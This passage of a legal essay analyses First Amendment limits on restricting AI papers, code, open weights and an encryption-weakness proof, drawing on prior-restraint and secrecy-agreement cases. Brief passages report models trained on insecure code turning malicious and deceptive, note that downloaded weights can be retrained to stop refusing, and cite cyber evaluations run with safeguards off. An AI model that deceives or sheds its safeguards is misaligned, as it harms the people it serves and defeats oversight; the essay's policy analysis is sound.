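In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that papers, code and model weights are protected speech. He relies on the right to receive information and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies make protected editorial choices when they select and arrange other people's posts. In his view, an AI company does the same when it selects training data and decides what its model will refuse to do. Paradis (2024) also builds on *Moody* in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*.

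*Moody* is uncertain support. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Barrett's remark, in a separate opinion, that an algorithm may just carry out a person's expressive choice. In the same opinion, she questioned whether this would still hold if a company let an AI tool decide for itself what counts as hateful. A developer chooses a model's general manner, but nobody at the company chooses the particular sentences a user receives.

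Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, conclude that model outputs are not speech because models lack intentions, and that users therefore have no right to receive them. The law professor Peter Salib agrees that outputs are not protected speech but thinks rules about them still get some First Amendment review, because they limit listening and the tools people use to speak, much as a rule on loudspeakers does. Mark and Scher treat a model as an instrument of its user, so someone who asks a model to draft a political leaflet and then prints it is speaking, however much of the wording the model produced.

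Salib's approach fits the older cases best. It explains why the government could not forbid a chatbot from criticizing the President, and it does not require judges to decide whether a machine means what it says. It also allows ordinary safety rules.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered part of this question, whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbot. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling on the question.

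### How national security claims fare

A federal statute made it a crime to give training or expert advice to organizations the government had designated as terrorist. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach two such organizations, one Kurdish and one Tamil, how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct, so intermediate scrutiny should apply. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, because the group would break the law only by communicating a message. He applied a more demanding standard, but the government still won by six votes to three.

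The majority deferred to officials' judgment that any help, even peaceful help, frees an organization's resources for violence. Mark and Scher see a parallel with open releases, since a free and capable model would save a dangerous group money and effort. But Roberts stressed that the statute covered only speech directed by a terrorist organization or coordinated with it. He expressly said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that such organizations find useful. Researchers who post a paper for anyone to read speak independently, so the case helps the government much less than its victory there would suggest.

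*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is more useful to the government. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress's worry that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users had nothing to do with what the videos say. Applying intermediate scrutiny, the justices gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do.

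The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate which videos Americans saw, but the Court did not rely on that concern, which is about content. Similarly, Congress would have a strong case for a law on AI models if it feared what a model does to a computer network, but a much weaker case if it feared what people would learn from reading the model's answers.

### Whether an ability is content or function

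Suppose Congress forbids the open release of any model that can break into a well-defended test network without human help. Testers can apply this rule by running the model and seeing whether it gets in, without reading any message or judging what it teaches. *Corley* and *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022) suggest that such a rule is content-neutral. In *Green*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. found that the copyright law at issue in *Corley* was aimed at tools for unlocking protected works, not at the ideas in the code.

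Suppose instead that the rule covers any model that can explain how to make a nerve agent. That ability involves saying something, and testers have to read the model's answers to measure it. Mark and Scher expect that courts may treat such tests as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The government could reply that it wants only to prevent poisonings, not to restrict chemistry lessons. It made much the same argument in *Humanitarian Law Project*, and Chief Justice Roberts rejected it. The rule might still survive strict scrutiny, because the danger is grave and a rule limited to working instructions would restrict little else.

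A model that writes attack code falls between these examples. If it runs the code itself, testers can measure the break-in, but if it only prints the code for a person to use, the rule comes closer to regulating an answer. Rozenshtein's distinction between controls on weights and controls on dangerous outputs also applies here, because Congress can define forbidden weights by what the model does but can hardly define forbidden answers without describing their content.

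Even a neutral test may affect other speech. Mark and Scher point out that training a model to change one behaviour can alter its behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious and deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to code. A developer that retrains a model to pass the government's hacking test could therefore change how the model discusses politics. This would probably not make the test content-based, but a judge could count it as part of the burden on speech.

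Neutral wording also doesn't protect a rule from a First Amendment challenge if officials adopted it to punish a speaker. In early 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. EFF argued that this was retaliation, and a court temporarily blocked the sanctions. The First Amendment issue was Anthropic's public stance, not whether its models are protected speech.

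### The training paper

The university researchers want to post a paper on cheaper training, together with their code. If Congress had passed a law classifying research that makes models more capable, the law would be content-based as applied to the paper's prose and mathematics, and a court would apply strict scrutiny. The government has a compelling interest in keeping hostile armies from getting better AI. But the paper harms nobody until somebody with a large data centre uses it to train a dangerous model. The law would also stop every American researcher with a similar idea from publishing it, while foreign laboratories could still publish theirs. A judge would very likely find the law too broad and not very effective.

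The doctoral student's nationality would not change the result either. The Supreme Court recognized in 1945 that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech, and the American authors have their own rights in any case.

The paper might also print forty lines of working Python that carry out the central step. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers this code without further inquiry. The code should also pass Krause's test, because it is readable source code written by researchers for other researchers, and it states the procedure more exactly than prose can. A reader can also type it in and run it, but that does not make it purely functional.

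Officials might offer to let the authors publish the explanation without the code. Commerce drew a similar line in the 1990s, when it told Junger that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence but would need one for the electronic version. If Congress aimed such a rule only at what code does when it runs, judges might apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would still have to show that the rule had a real benefit. Leaving out the forty lines would protect nobody, because a competent programmer could rewrite them from the description in an afternoon.

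The answer could change if the forty lines of code were an attack. Code that shuts down a particular model of power-grid controller does harm as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a description of the flaw may leave an attacker with weeks of difficult work. A narrow law against publishing the working code until the manufacturer has repaired the controller would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. The researchers could still publish the description. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who brought the 2022 case, had planned a book containing code for getting around digital locks. The government told the court that the book would not break the law, so it evidently saw a difference between teaching with code and supplying a tool.

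The full training code that the university researchers plan to post is longer and more convenient than the forty lines. Someone could download it and start training the same day, so its function matters more. But it is still source code that other researchers read, check and build on, and the government would have trouble showing that withholding the code helps much once the paper is public.

### The open-weights release

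The company with the open-weights model has a weaker case. *Junger* does not help it directly, because weights are not source code. In the Third Circuit, the company would have to plead the kind of facts that Defense Distributed left out. It could say that researchers will study the weights and that ordinary people will use the model to write and get information. The government would answer that nobody reads the file and that the model breaks into networks. A careful judge might avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*, by assuming that it does and asking whether the law satisfies it.

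If the law applies to models based on their tested ability to break into networks, intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. Protecting hospitals and power companies from attack is plainly an important interest. The company could still communicate by publishing its methods and offering the model remotely, where it can block attacks and close the accounts of people who attempt them.

The company's best argument would be that the same weights can also translate letters and explain tax forms, so the ban blocks much harmless speech along with the hacking help. The government could reply that no smaller restriction works, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. That reply is convincing unless the company can show that it can remove the hacking skill itself, in which case the law should let it release the altered version.

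If people can already download a foreign model that is equally good at breaking into networks, the company could also argue that the ban protects nobody. Anthropic made a similar argument in defence of Fable. The government would need test results showing that the new model is substantially more dangerous than those already available, but with such results it would probably win.

The technical report that accompanies the weights is a scientific paper like any other. A law that let officials block downloads of the weights would not by itself let them forbid the company to explain how it built the model.

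## Orders and licences that stop publication in advance

Strict scrutiny applies even when the government prosecutes an author after publication. Blocking publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To impose one, the government can ask a judge for an injunction against a single author, or Congress can require everyone in a field to get permission before publishing.

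### Why judges distrust advance bans

Distrust of restraints imposed before publication is older than the Constitution. English printers once needed a government licence. After Parliament let that system lapse, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described freedom of the press as the absence of such restraints. In his account, someone who published "improper, mischievous or illegal" matter could still be punished.

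Stopping publication in advance also raises practical problems. When the government prosecutes after publication, it has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the publication broke the law, and meanwhile anyone can read the text and judge it. Before publication, a judge has to predict what harm a text will do when hardly anyone outside the government has examined it. Someone who disobeys an injunction against publishing can be jailed for contempt of court, and generally may not argue in defence that the order was unconstitutional.

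The difference between blocking publication and punishing it afterwards is easy to overstate. The threat of ten years in prison may deter a mathematician more effectively than a two-week court order, and the order at least makes her legal position clear before she takes the risk. But an injunction also stops authors who would have risked prosecution, and if officials have misjudged a paper, it prevents readers from finding the mistake.

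An order that classifies a particular author's manuscript and threatens prison for publishing it is a prior restraint, even if no judge has issued an injunction. Mark and Scher quote a 1993 Supreme Court definition that covers administrative as well as judicial orders. They argue that classifying research is not by itself a prior restraint, because the government must still enforce the classification. Their argument is right for a newspaper that holds leaked documents, since the markings on them are instructions to government employees. It is less convincing when officials tell private researchers that their own work is secret. A general criminal law against publishing working attacks on encryption would be different, because no official would single out a paper before publication.

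### Near v. Minnesota

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper full of antisemitic abuse. It accused the police chief of graft and of illicit relations with gangsters. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge shut down Near's after nine issues. Near could have avoided the ban only by proving that his accusations were true and that he had published them with good motives.

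The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that making a publisher satisfy a judge in this way was "of the essence of censorship". The officials whom Near had accused could sue him for libel instead.

Hughes accepted a few exceptions. He wrote that a government at war might stop people from publishing "the sailing dates of transports" or the number and location of its troops. Government lawyers have relied on that sentence ever since. A sailing date is a plain fact that an enemy submarine can use within hours and that loses its value once the ship has docked. Most science is very different, but an attack on encryption can come closer, because a practical method of reading a navy's messages would reveal when its ships sail.

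### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times*, followed by the *Washington Post*, began publishing a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after hearing the case.

The Court's joint opinion is three paragraphs long. The justices repeated that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint, added that the government has a heavy burden of justifying one, and agreed with the lower courts that the government had not met that burden. They did not explain what would have been enough. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion, and lawyers look to those for an answer.

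The best-known test comes from Justice Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice White joined. Stewart was convinced the government was right about some of the documents, but he could not say that disclosing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher attribute this phrase to the joint opinion, which makes it look more authoritative than it is.

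Justice Stewart's test is still a reasonable guide to what the government has to prove. Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press at all. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troop ship at sea, and he ruled out bans based on "surmise or conjecture". Counting Stewart and White, five justices would not have allowed a restraint in that case on a weaker showing than Stewart's test requires.

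A statute might have changed the result. White stressed that the government had no "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization" for an injunction. Justice Marshall thought the courts could not forbid what Congress had declined to forbid, and in 1917 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the President ban the publication of defence information in wartime. If Congress now authorized injunctions against publishing a narrow class of AI research, the government could argue that White and Marshall might have voted the other way, forming a majority with the three dissenters.

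### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, a U.S. District Court granted the government such an order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive* was a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, one of its freelance writers, had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons gave the public a false sense of security. Zhang and Henderson recount that he interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and based his account on what he could gather publicly.

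On 27 February 1979 the department received a copy of the article, with a letter from the managing editor asking it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret by law no matter who produces it, and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer said the magazine would publish anyway unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March.

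The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act's ban on disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe the disclosure would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. It also relied on the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before such a disclosure. The magazine's lawyers argued that other countries already had the information or could easily find it. The government conceded that parts of the article were already public but said nobody had published its central concepts together before.

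Scientists on both sides submitted written testimony. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose own article on the bomb *Scientific American* had cut in 1950, stated for the government that the design concepts did not appear in the public literature. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of documents from the case, includes an opposing statement that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. According to the statement, the magazine's experts thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the secret from public sources.

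On 26 March Warren sided with the government and issued the injunction. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He had first offered to send the dispute to five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, but the mediation did not go ahead.

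The order restricted discussion of the article as well as the article itself. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained in a June recording kept by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm or deny what others published. He found it hard even to explain the case to the public.

Meanwhile, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* looked for the secret in public libraries and wrote two articles about what he found. Two government reports on hydrogen bombs also turned out to have been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library for years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. The government agreed that one of them contained all three concepts it was trying to protect.

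In the U.S. District Court's June ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren refused the magazine's request to lift the injunction. He found that the newspaper articles were too speculative to reveal the secret and that an official mistake was not enough to put the library reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read the reports.

In September, before an appeals court ruled, the Madison *Press Connection* published a letter describing how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with help from the article.

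Warren's ruling has little formal weight today. It was a preliminary decision that one district judge reached in under three weeks, and it binds no other judge. A government lawyer would still cite it, because it is the only decision applying the born-secret rule to a private author's work against a First Amendment defence. Warren wrote that the statute was the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, but he also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without it. This second conclusion would help the government much more in an AI case, because no such statute covers AI, but it was unnecessary to his decision and he barely defended it.

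His reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. Warren found that the damage would be direct and immediate because the article might help some country build a bomb sooner. But building a bomb could have taken many years, and any damage depended on what foreign governments chose to do. His comparison of risks is also weak, because if the possibility of annihilation always outweighs freedom of speech, the government can win by describing a terrible enough danger, however unlikely. An official who believes that superhuman AI could kill everyone could use the same argument against the training paper.

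### An order against the encryption proof

Suppose the company decides to publish the encryption proof, which shows that a widely used scheme is weaker than people believed, and the government asks a judge to stop it. The government would have to establish four things:

1. Publication would do grave harm.
2. The harm would follow directly and soon.
3. The method is still secret, and an order can keep it secret.
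4. No narrower measure, such as a delay before publication, would prevent the harm.

Whether the harm is grave depends on how much the proof weakens the scheme. If it cuts the work of breaking a message from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup>, it will astonish cryptographers, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If it cuts the work to 2<sup>60</sup> steps, the same machine would need about a second. The government would have to prove which kind of result this was.

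Officials' public statements might not help them do so. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their findings in December, the NSA called the findings a significant threat, but it and two other federal bodies also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A lawyer defending a similar paper would quote the word "immediate".

Judges don't always accept officials' national security claims either. In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, reads the decision as a warning to officials who make flimsy claims that businesses threaten security. That case concerned sanctions on a company, and the government would face a heavier burden in defending a ban on publication.

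For the harm to follow directly and soon, an attacker would have to turn the mathematics into working software, obtain protected messages and find enough computing power. Evidence from 2026 does help the government on this point. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December, reports tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network had done so only in April.

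Results on real products are less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 per cent of the hard challenges. OpenAI put Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, that category covers models that can independently develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out an entire attack on a tough target when given a high-level goal.

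With a model like this, an attacker could probably turn a published proof into software much faster than a team of specialists could have a few years ago. But the British institute tested break-ins to networks, not codebreaking, so its results support this only indirectly. It had also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those refusals would slow an ordinary criminal but do little against a foreign intelligence service with a strong model of its own.

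The company can't fully answer by saying that any harm would come from the attackers, because a newspaper that prints a sailing date doesn't sink the ship either. How much work the publication leaves for the enemy matters more. A tested program that reads messages in seconds leaves almost none, while a theorem that shows where to begin looking may leave years of work, even with a model's help.

The government is in a better position to keep this secret than it was in 1979. Morland's sources were scattered across public libraries, but the encryption proof is on one company's servers. However, an American judge has no power to stop a laboratory in Beijing from finding the same weakness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. It cautioned that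 open models may not match the most recent advances as quickly. An order might therefore protect the secret for some months, but a judge would have little reason to believe it could do so permanently.

A public lawsuit over a paper about a particular encryption scheme could also shorten that time, because rivals would learn which scheme to target with their own models. Filing under seal would reduce this danger, but Knoll's experience shows how much it limits public discussion of the government's actions.

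The government would have the most trouble showing that no narrower measure would work. Castro recommends responsible disclosure, in which researchers privately warn those who can repair a flaw before publishing it. If the company has offered to wait six months while banks and software makers replace the scheme, the government has to explain why that isn't enough. It could argue that no repair will protect old messages an adversary has already recorded. That might justify a longer delay or the removal of a few key steps, but it would hardly justify suppressing the whole proof permanently, since another laboratory will probably find it anyway.

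A judge might order a delay of a few months if the government could show that the proof makes an attack practical with few resources, that banks and agencies still depend on the scheme, and that the company refuses to wait. The comparison with the sailing dates would then be fairly close. But in the test item, the government should lose because the proof shows only an unexpected weakness and a possible starting point for an attack.

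Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction at this point", and warned that this might still be true when a court ruled. Testers have since demonstrated a dangerous ability, though on simulated networks and in controlled trials. Their results answer the objection that dangerous AI is pure speculation, and are useful evidence in a case about releasing the weights of a model with the same ability, because anyone who downloads the weights can use that ability the same day. The results are much weaker evidence for stopping publication of the training paper, because nobody can say that a cheaper way to train models will "surely" cause damage, let alone immediately.

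### Licences and the Baltimore cinema

An injunction affects one author, and only after the government has gone to court. A licensing law requires every author to get permission before publishing, including the great majority whose work is harmless.

The basic limits on licensing laws come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. It convicted Ronald Freedman of showing *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it first, although the state admitted that the film was harmless and would have received a licence.

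The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The law gave the board no deadline, and if the board refused a licence, the cinema had to sue and prove its case while the film could not be shown. In the one reported case that showed how long this took, the first court decision came after four months and the final one after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but few cinemas would spend months in court over one film. Justice Brennan observed that "the censor's business is to censor", which makes a board less sensitive to free speech than a court.

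Brennan required three safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Any ban in the meantime may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

He gave the example of a New York law on obscene books, under which a court held a hearing one day after the two sides had filed their arguments and decided within two days of the hearing. In 1971 the Court allowed more time when customs officers seized obscene imports, giving the officers 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to finish the case.

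Mark and Scher list four similar requirements for licensing AI models: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They add that a content-neutral scheme may not need to meet them. A licence that depends only on whether a model can break into a test network might count as content-neutral, but a review of papers could not, because the reviewers would have to judge what each paper teaches.

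*Freedman* concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so the court only had to decide whether a film was obscene. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan himself wrote that *Freedman* was "not in point" for this reason. Scientific papers are protected, so to block one on encryption, the government would have to follow the *Freedman* procedure and also prove something close to Stewart's direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

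### A review procedure for AI papers

Suppose Congress requires review only for unpublished, working methods of defeating encryption standards in current use, and publishes a list of those standards. Researchers could publish everything else, including the training paper, without asking permission.

| Day | What happens | If the government misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The author submits the paper through a secure system and receives a dated receipt. | The author may count the day of submission as day 0 anyway. |
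| 5 | The agency clears the paper or identifies, in writing, the passages it objects to and the danger in each. | The author may publish. |
| 8 | The agency asks a federal court for an order covering those passages. | The author may publish. |
| 12 | The judge hears both sides. The author's lawyer and an independent cryptographer see all the evidence, with clearances if necessary. | The temporary ban ends. |
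| 15 | The judge decides, with written reasons and a public summary. | The temporary ban ends. |
| 45 | An appeals court decides any appeal. | The order ends. |
| 180 | The order expires. The agency may seek another only with new evidence. | The author may publish. |

At the hearing, the agency would carry the whole burden of proof, by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The agency would have to show that the method works at a realistic cost, that it is not already public, and that publishing it now would directly cause grave damage. It would also have to show why a shorter delay or a smaller cut would not be enough. The author would not have to prove that the paper is useful or that their motives are good, which was the burden Minnesota put on Near.

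During the review, the author could say publicly that an agency had objected to a paper and name the agency. Otherwise, officials could suppress papers without outsiders knowing how often they did so. The statute could also protect an author who honestly and reasonably believed that a paper did not need review, because it often takes months of work to tell whether an attack "works".

Fifteen days from submission to a judge's decision would be fast for a technical dispute, but the schedule is plausible if the agency reviews a few dozen papers a year. If Congress extended the duty to all research that makes models more capable, the agency would either miss its deadlines or object to papers it had hardly read.

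The procedure meets the *Freedman* safeguards, but it might still be unconstitutional. In 1971 Brennan argued that even the brief orders delaying the newspapers' publication violated the First Amendment, and that giving judges time to examine the government's claim did not excuse them. On that view, a five-day wait for an ordinary cryptographer is too long unless the government has first proved its case. Of the other justices in the majority, only Black and Douglas went that far. A court that accepted the scheme would probably do so because the category was tiny and the wait short.

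### When the criteria are secret

These safeguards depend on a standard that authors and judges can read. If the list of protected encryption schemes were classified, a researcher could not know which papers to submit. If the agency refused permission because a paper crossed a secret threshold, the author's lawyer could not argue that the paper fell below it. The agency would formally carry the burden of proof, but nobody outside the government could contest its evidence.

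The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing models already raises this problem. Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework is officially voluntary and covers models, not papers, but a compulsory version would have trouble meeting the first of Mark and Scher's four requirements, clear standards.

Officials have reason to keep some details secret. But Congress can publish the rule, for example one covering "a practical attack on a listed standard", and let the agency keep the evidence about a particular system secret. The judge and a cleared lawyer for the author would see it.

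This compromise has a drawback. White warned in 1971 that a ruling based on sealed material would give other courts little guidance, because they could not see what the government had proved. If judges sealed every case about AI papers, researchers would know that the government sometimes wins but not why. A public summary of the type of attack and the length of the delay would help, but only if judges resist the agency's requests to shorten it to a sentence.

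### Punishment after publication

The government can still prosecute after losing its request for an injunction. White wrote that the newspapers' victory did not make them immune from criminal charges, and pointed to the Espionage Act, the main federal law against disclosing defence secrets. The offences most relevant here carry up to ten years in prison.

Section 793(e) punishes anyone with unauthorized possession of defence information who wilfully communicates it to a person not entitled to receive it. If the charge concerns information rather than a document, the person must also have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The justices disagreed about whether this covers the press. Douglas noted that three other sections of the Act mention publishing, while section 793 refers only to communicating. White thought newspapers could still be prosecuted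 under it, at least if they kept the documents. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. The case against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, ended without a ruling from the Court because he pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information.

The section fits the encryption proof badly. The company's possession of its own work is not unauthorized, and no official has decided who is entitled to receive it. The phrase "national defense" is broad enough to include codebreaking, but prosecutors have used the section against people who passed on the government's secrets, not their own discoveries.

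Section 798 looks more promising for the government because it concerns cryptography and expressly forbids publishing. Congress added it in 1950 for what a House committee called "only a small category of classified matter". It covers classified information about:

- the codes and cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government;
- the equipment that governments use for cryptography or for intercepting communications;
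- their interception activities; and
- anything learned by intercepting a foreign government's messages.

Prosecutors need not prove that the author meant to harm the United States, only that the author disclosed the information knowingly and wilfully.

A commercial encryption scheme that federal agencies also use might count as a cryptographic system "of the United States", so a prosecutor could argue that the proof reveals how to defeat one. But the information must also be classified, which the section defines as specifically designated by a federal agency for restricted distribution on national security grounds. The definition does not expressly require the government to own the information. Read alone, it might allow the author to be prosecuted for posting the company's proof the day after the NSA designated it.

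The better reading is that the agency needs a separate power to make the designation. Executive Order 13526 gives it no such power over private research that the government does not own, produce or control. Section 798 doesn't supply that power either, because it only punishes people who disclose secrets. The company would face serious legal risk only if its paper included classified information from the NSA, such as which military system uses the scheme.

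Congress could make it an offence to publish a working attack on a listed encryption standard within a set time after discovering it. Nobody would need permission to publish, so the government would not have to overcome the presumption against prior restraints. A court would still apply strict scrutiny, because the law would punish truthful speech for its content, but the offence would have a better chance of surviving that review than a licensing scheme. Prosecution would come too late to protect anyone whose messages an attacker had already read. A company with engineers in the United States and contracts at risk would probably obey the law, but an anonymous author abroad could ignore it.

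## Secrecy by agreement and secrecy under pressure

A government that cannot lawfully forbid an author to publish may still get the author to agree not to. Courts have repeatedly enforced secrecy promises made by intelligence officers, even when imposing the same restriction on a newspaper would have been an unconstitutional prior restraint. AI companies are now making secrecy promises too, and the legal force of those promises depends on what the company received in return and whether it was free to refuse.

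### What intelligence officers sign

Victor Marchetti joined the CIA in 1955 and signed an agreement to keep its secrets. After resigning in 1969, he published a spy novel and began writing about the agency for magazines, and the government sued him. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring him to submit such writing to the CIA for review. The CIA could remove only information that was classified and not already public, and it had to respond within 30 days. If it objected, Marchetti had to take the dispute to court, whereas *Freedman* places that burden on the censor.

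Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst in Saigon, published a book on the fall of South Vietnam without first submitting it to the agency, as his agreement required. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled 6–3 against him, without hearing oral argument, and gave the government all his profits from the book. The majority called the agreement a reasonable means of protecting a vital interest and did not apply strict scrutiny.

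In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former intelligence and military personnel challenged the modern review systems, under which the duty to submit writing can last for life. They complained of vague standards and long delays. One of them, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, had waited most of a year for clearance of a book. The appeals court applied *Snepp*'s reasonableness test and upheld the systems of four agencies, including the NSA.

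Marchetti and Snepp had signed secrecy agreements, and they had learned the secrets from the government while holding positions of trust. The trust seems to matter more than the agreement, because the Court wrote in a footnote in *Snepp* that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an express agreement. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), another appeals court said the CIA could not censor what a former officer had learned from public sources.

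Suppose a mathematician leaves the NSA, joins an AI company and helps write the encryption proof. She may well have to submit the paper to the NSA so that reviewers can check it for anything she learned there. If they find nothing, these cases give the NSA no power to suppress the proof merely because it is dangerous. *Snepp*'s penalty, the loss of profits, would not hurt her much, since a paper posted free online earns none.

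### The heart device contract

A research contract can also require secrecy. Around 1990 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered Stanford University about $1.5 million to study an artificial heart device. One clause required the researchers to give notice before publishing preliminary findings. The contracting officer could then block publication if the findings might harm the agency or lead people to wrong conclusions that endangered public health. Stanford refused the clause, and NIH gave the contract to another university.

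In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene ruled that the clause violated the First Amendment because its standards were too vague and it gave officials far too much control over scientists. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court had earlier that year let the government forbid abortion counselling in family planning projects it funded. But the staff in *Rust* could say what they liked outside the project, while the Stanford researchers could not have discussed their findings anywhere.

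Greene's decision applies a wider rule against unconstitutional conditions. The government often has no duty to offer a job, grant or contract, but it may not withhold one to make someone give up a constitutional right. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a teacher whose Texas college did not renew his contract after he criticized its governing board. In 2013 the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It explained that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

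*Snepp* and *Stanford* are compatible if the main question is what the government contributed, which was secrets in Snepp's case and money in Stanford's. A contractor who receives classified files can hardly object to keeping them secret, but money alone does not justify an open-ended power over a scientist's results. *Stanford* is a district court ruling and binds no other judge, and a precise clause about a real security danger would be easier to defend than the one Judge Greene reviewed. Still, *Stanford* is the closest precedent for a university asked to accept secrecy along with a federal AI grant.

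### Clearances for private researchers

Constantin writes that the clearance rule the NSA was reportedly considering for AI cryptography would be part of the toughest American restrictions on the subject since the 1990s. Whether researchers' consent would make the rule lawful depends on what they would lose by refusing.

Many AI researchers could accept clearances without raising any constitutional problem. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the August ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The NSA can require some Anthropic employees to sign secrecy agreements before telling them which military systems depend on a weak encryption scheme, and *Snepp* supports enforcing those agreements.

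The NSA might instead offer computing power or a contract on condition that the company submit all its cryptography papers, including those that use nothing from the government. The company could refuse and continue its own research. But the condition would control speech outside the joint project, so the company could invoke *Stanford* and the 2013 AIDS case.

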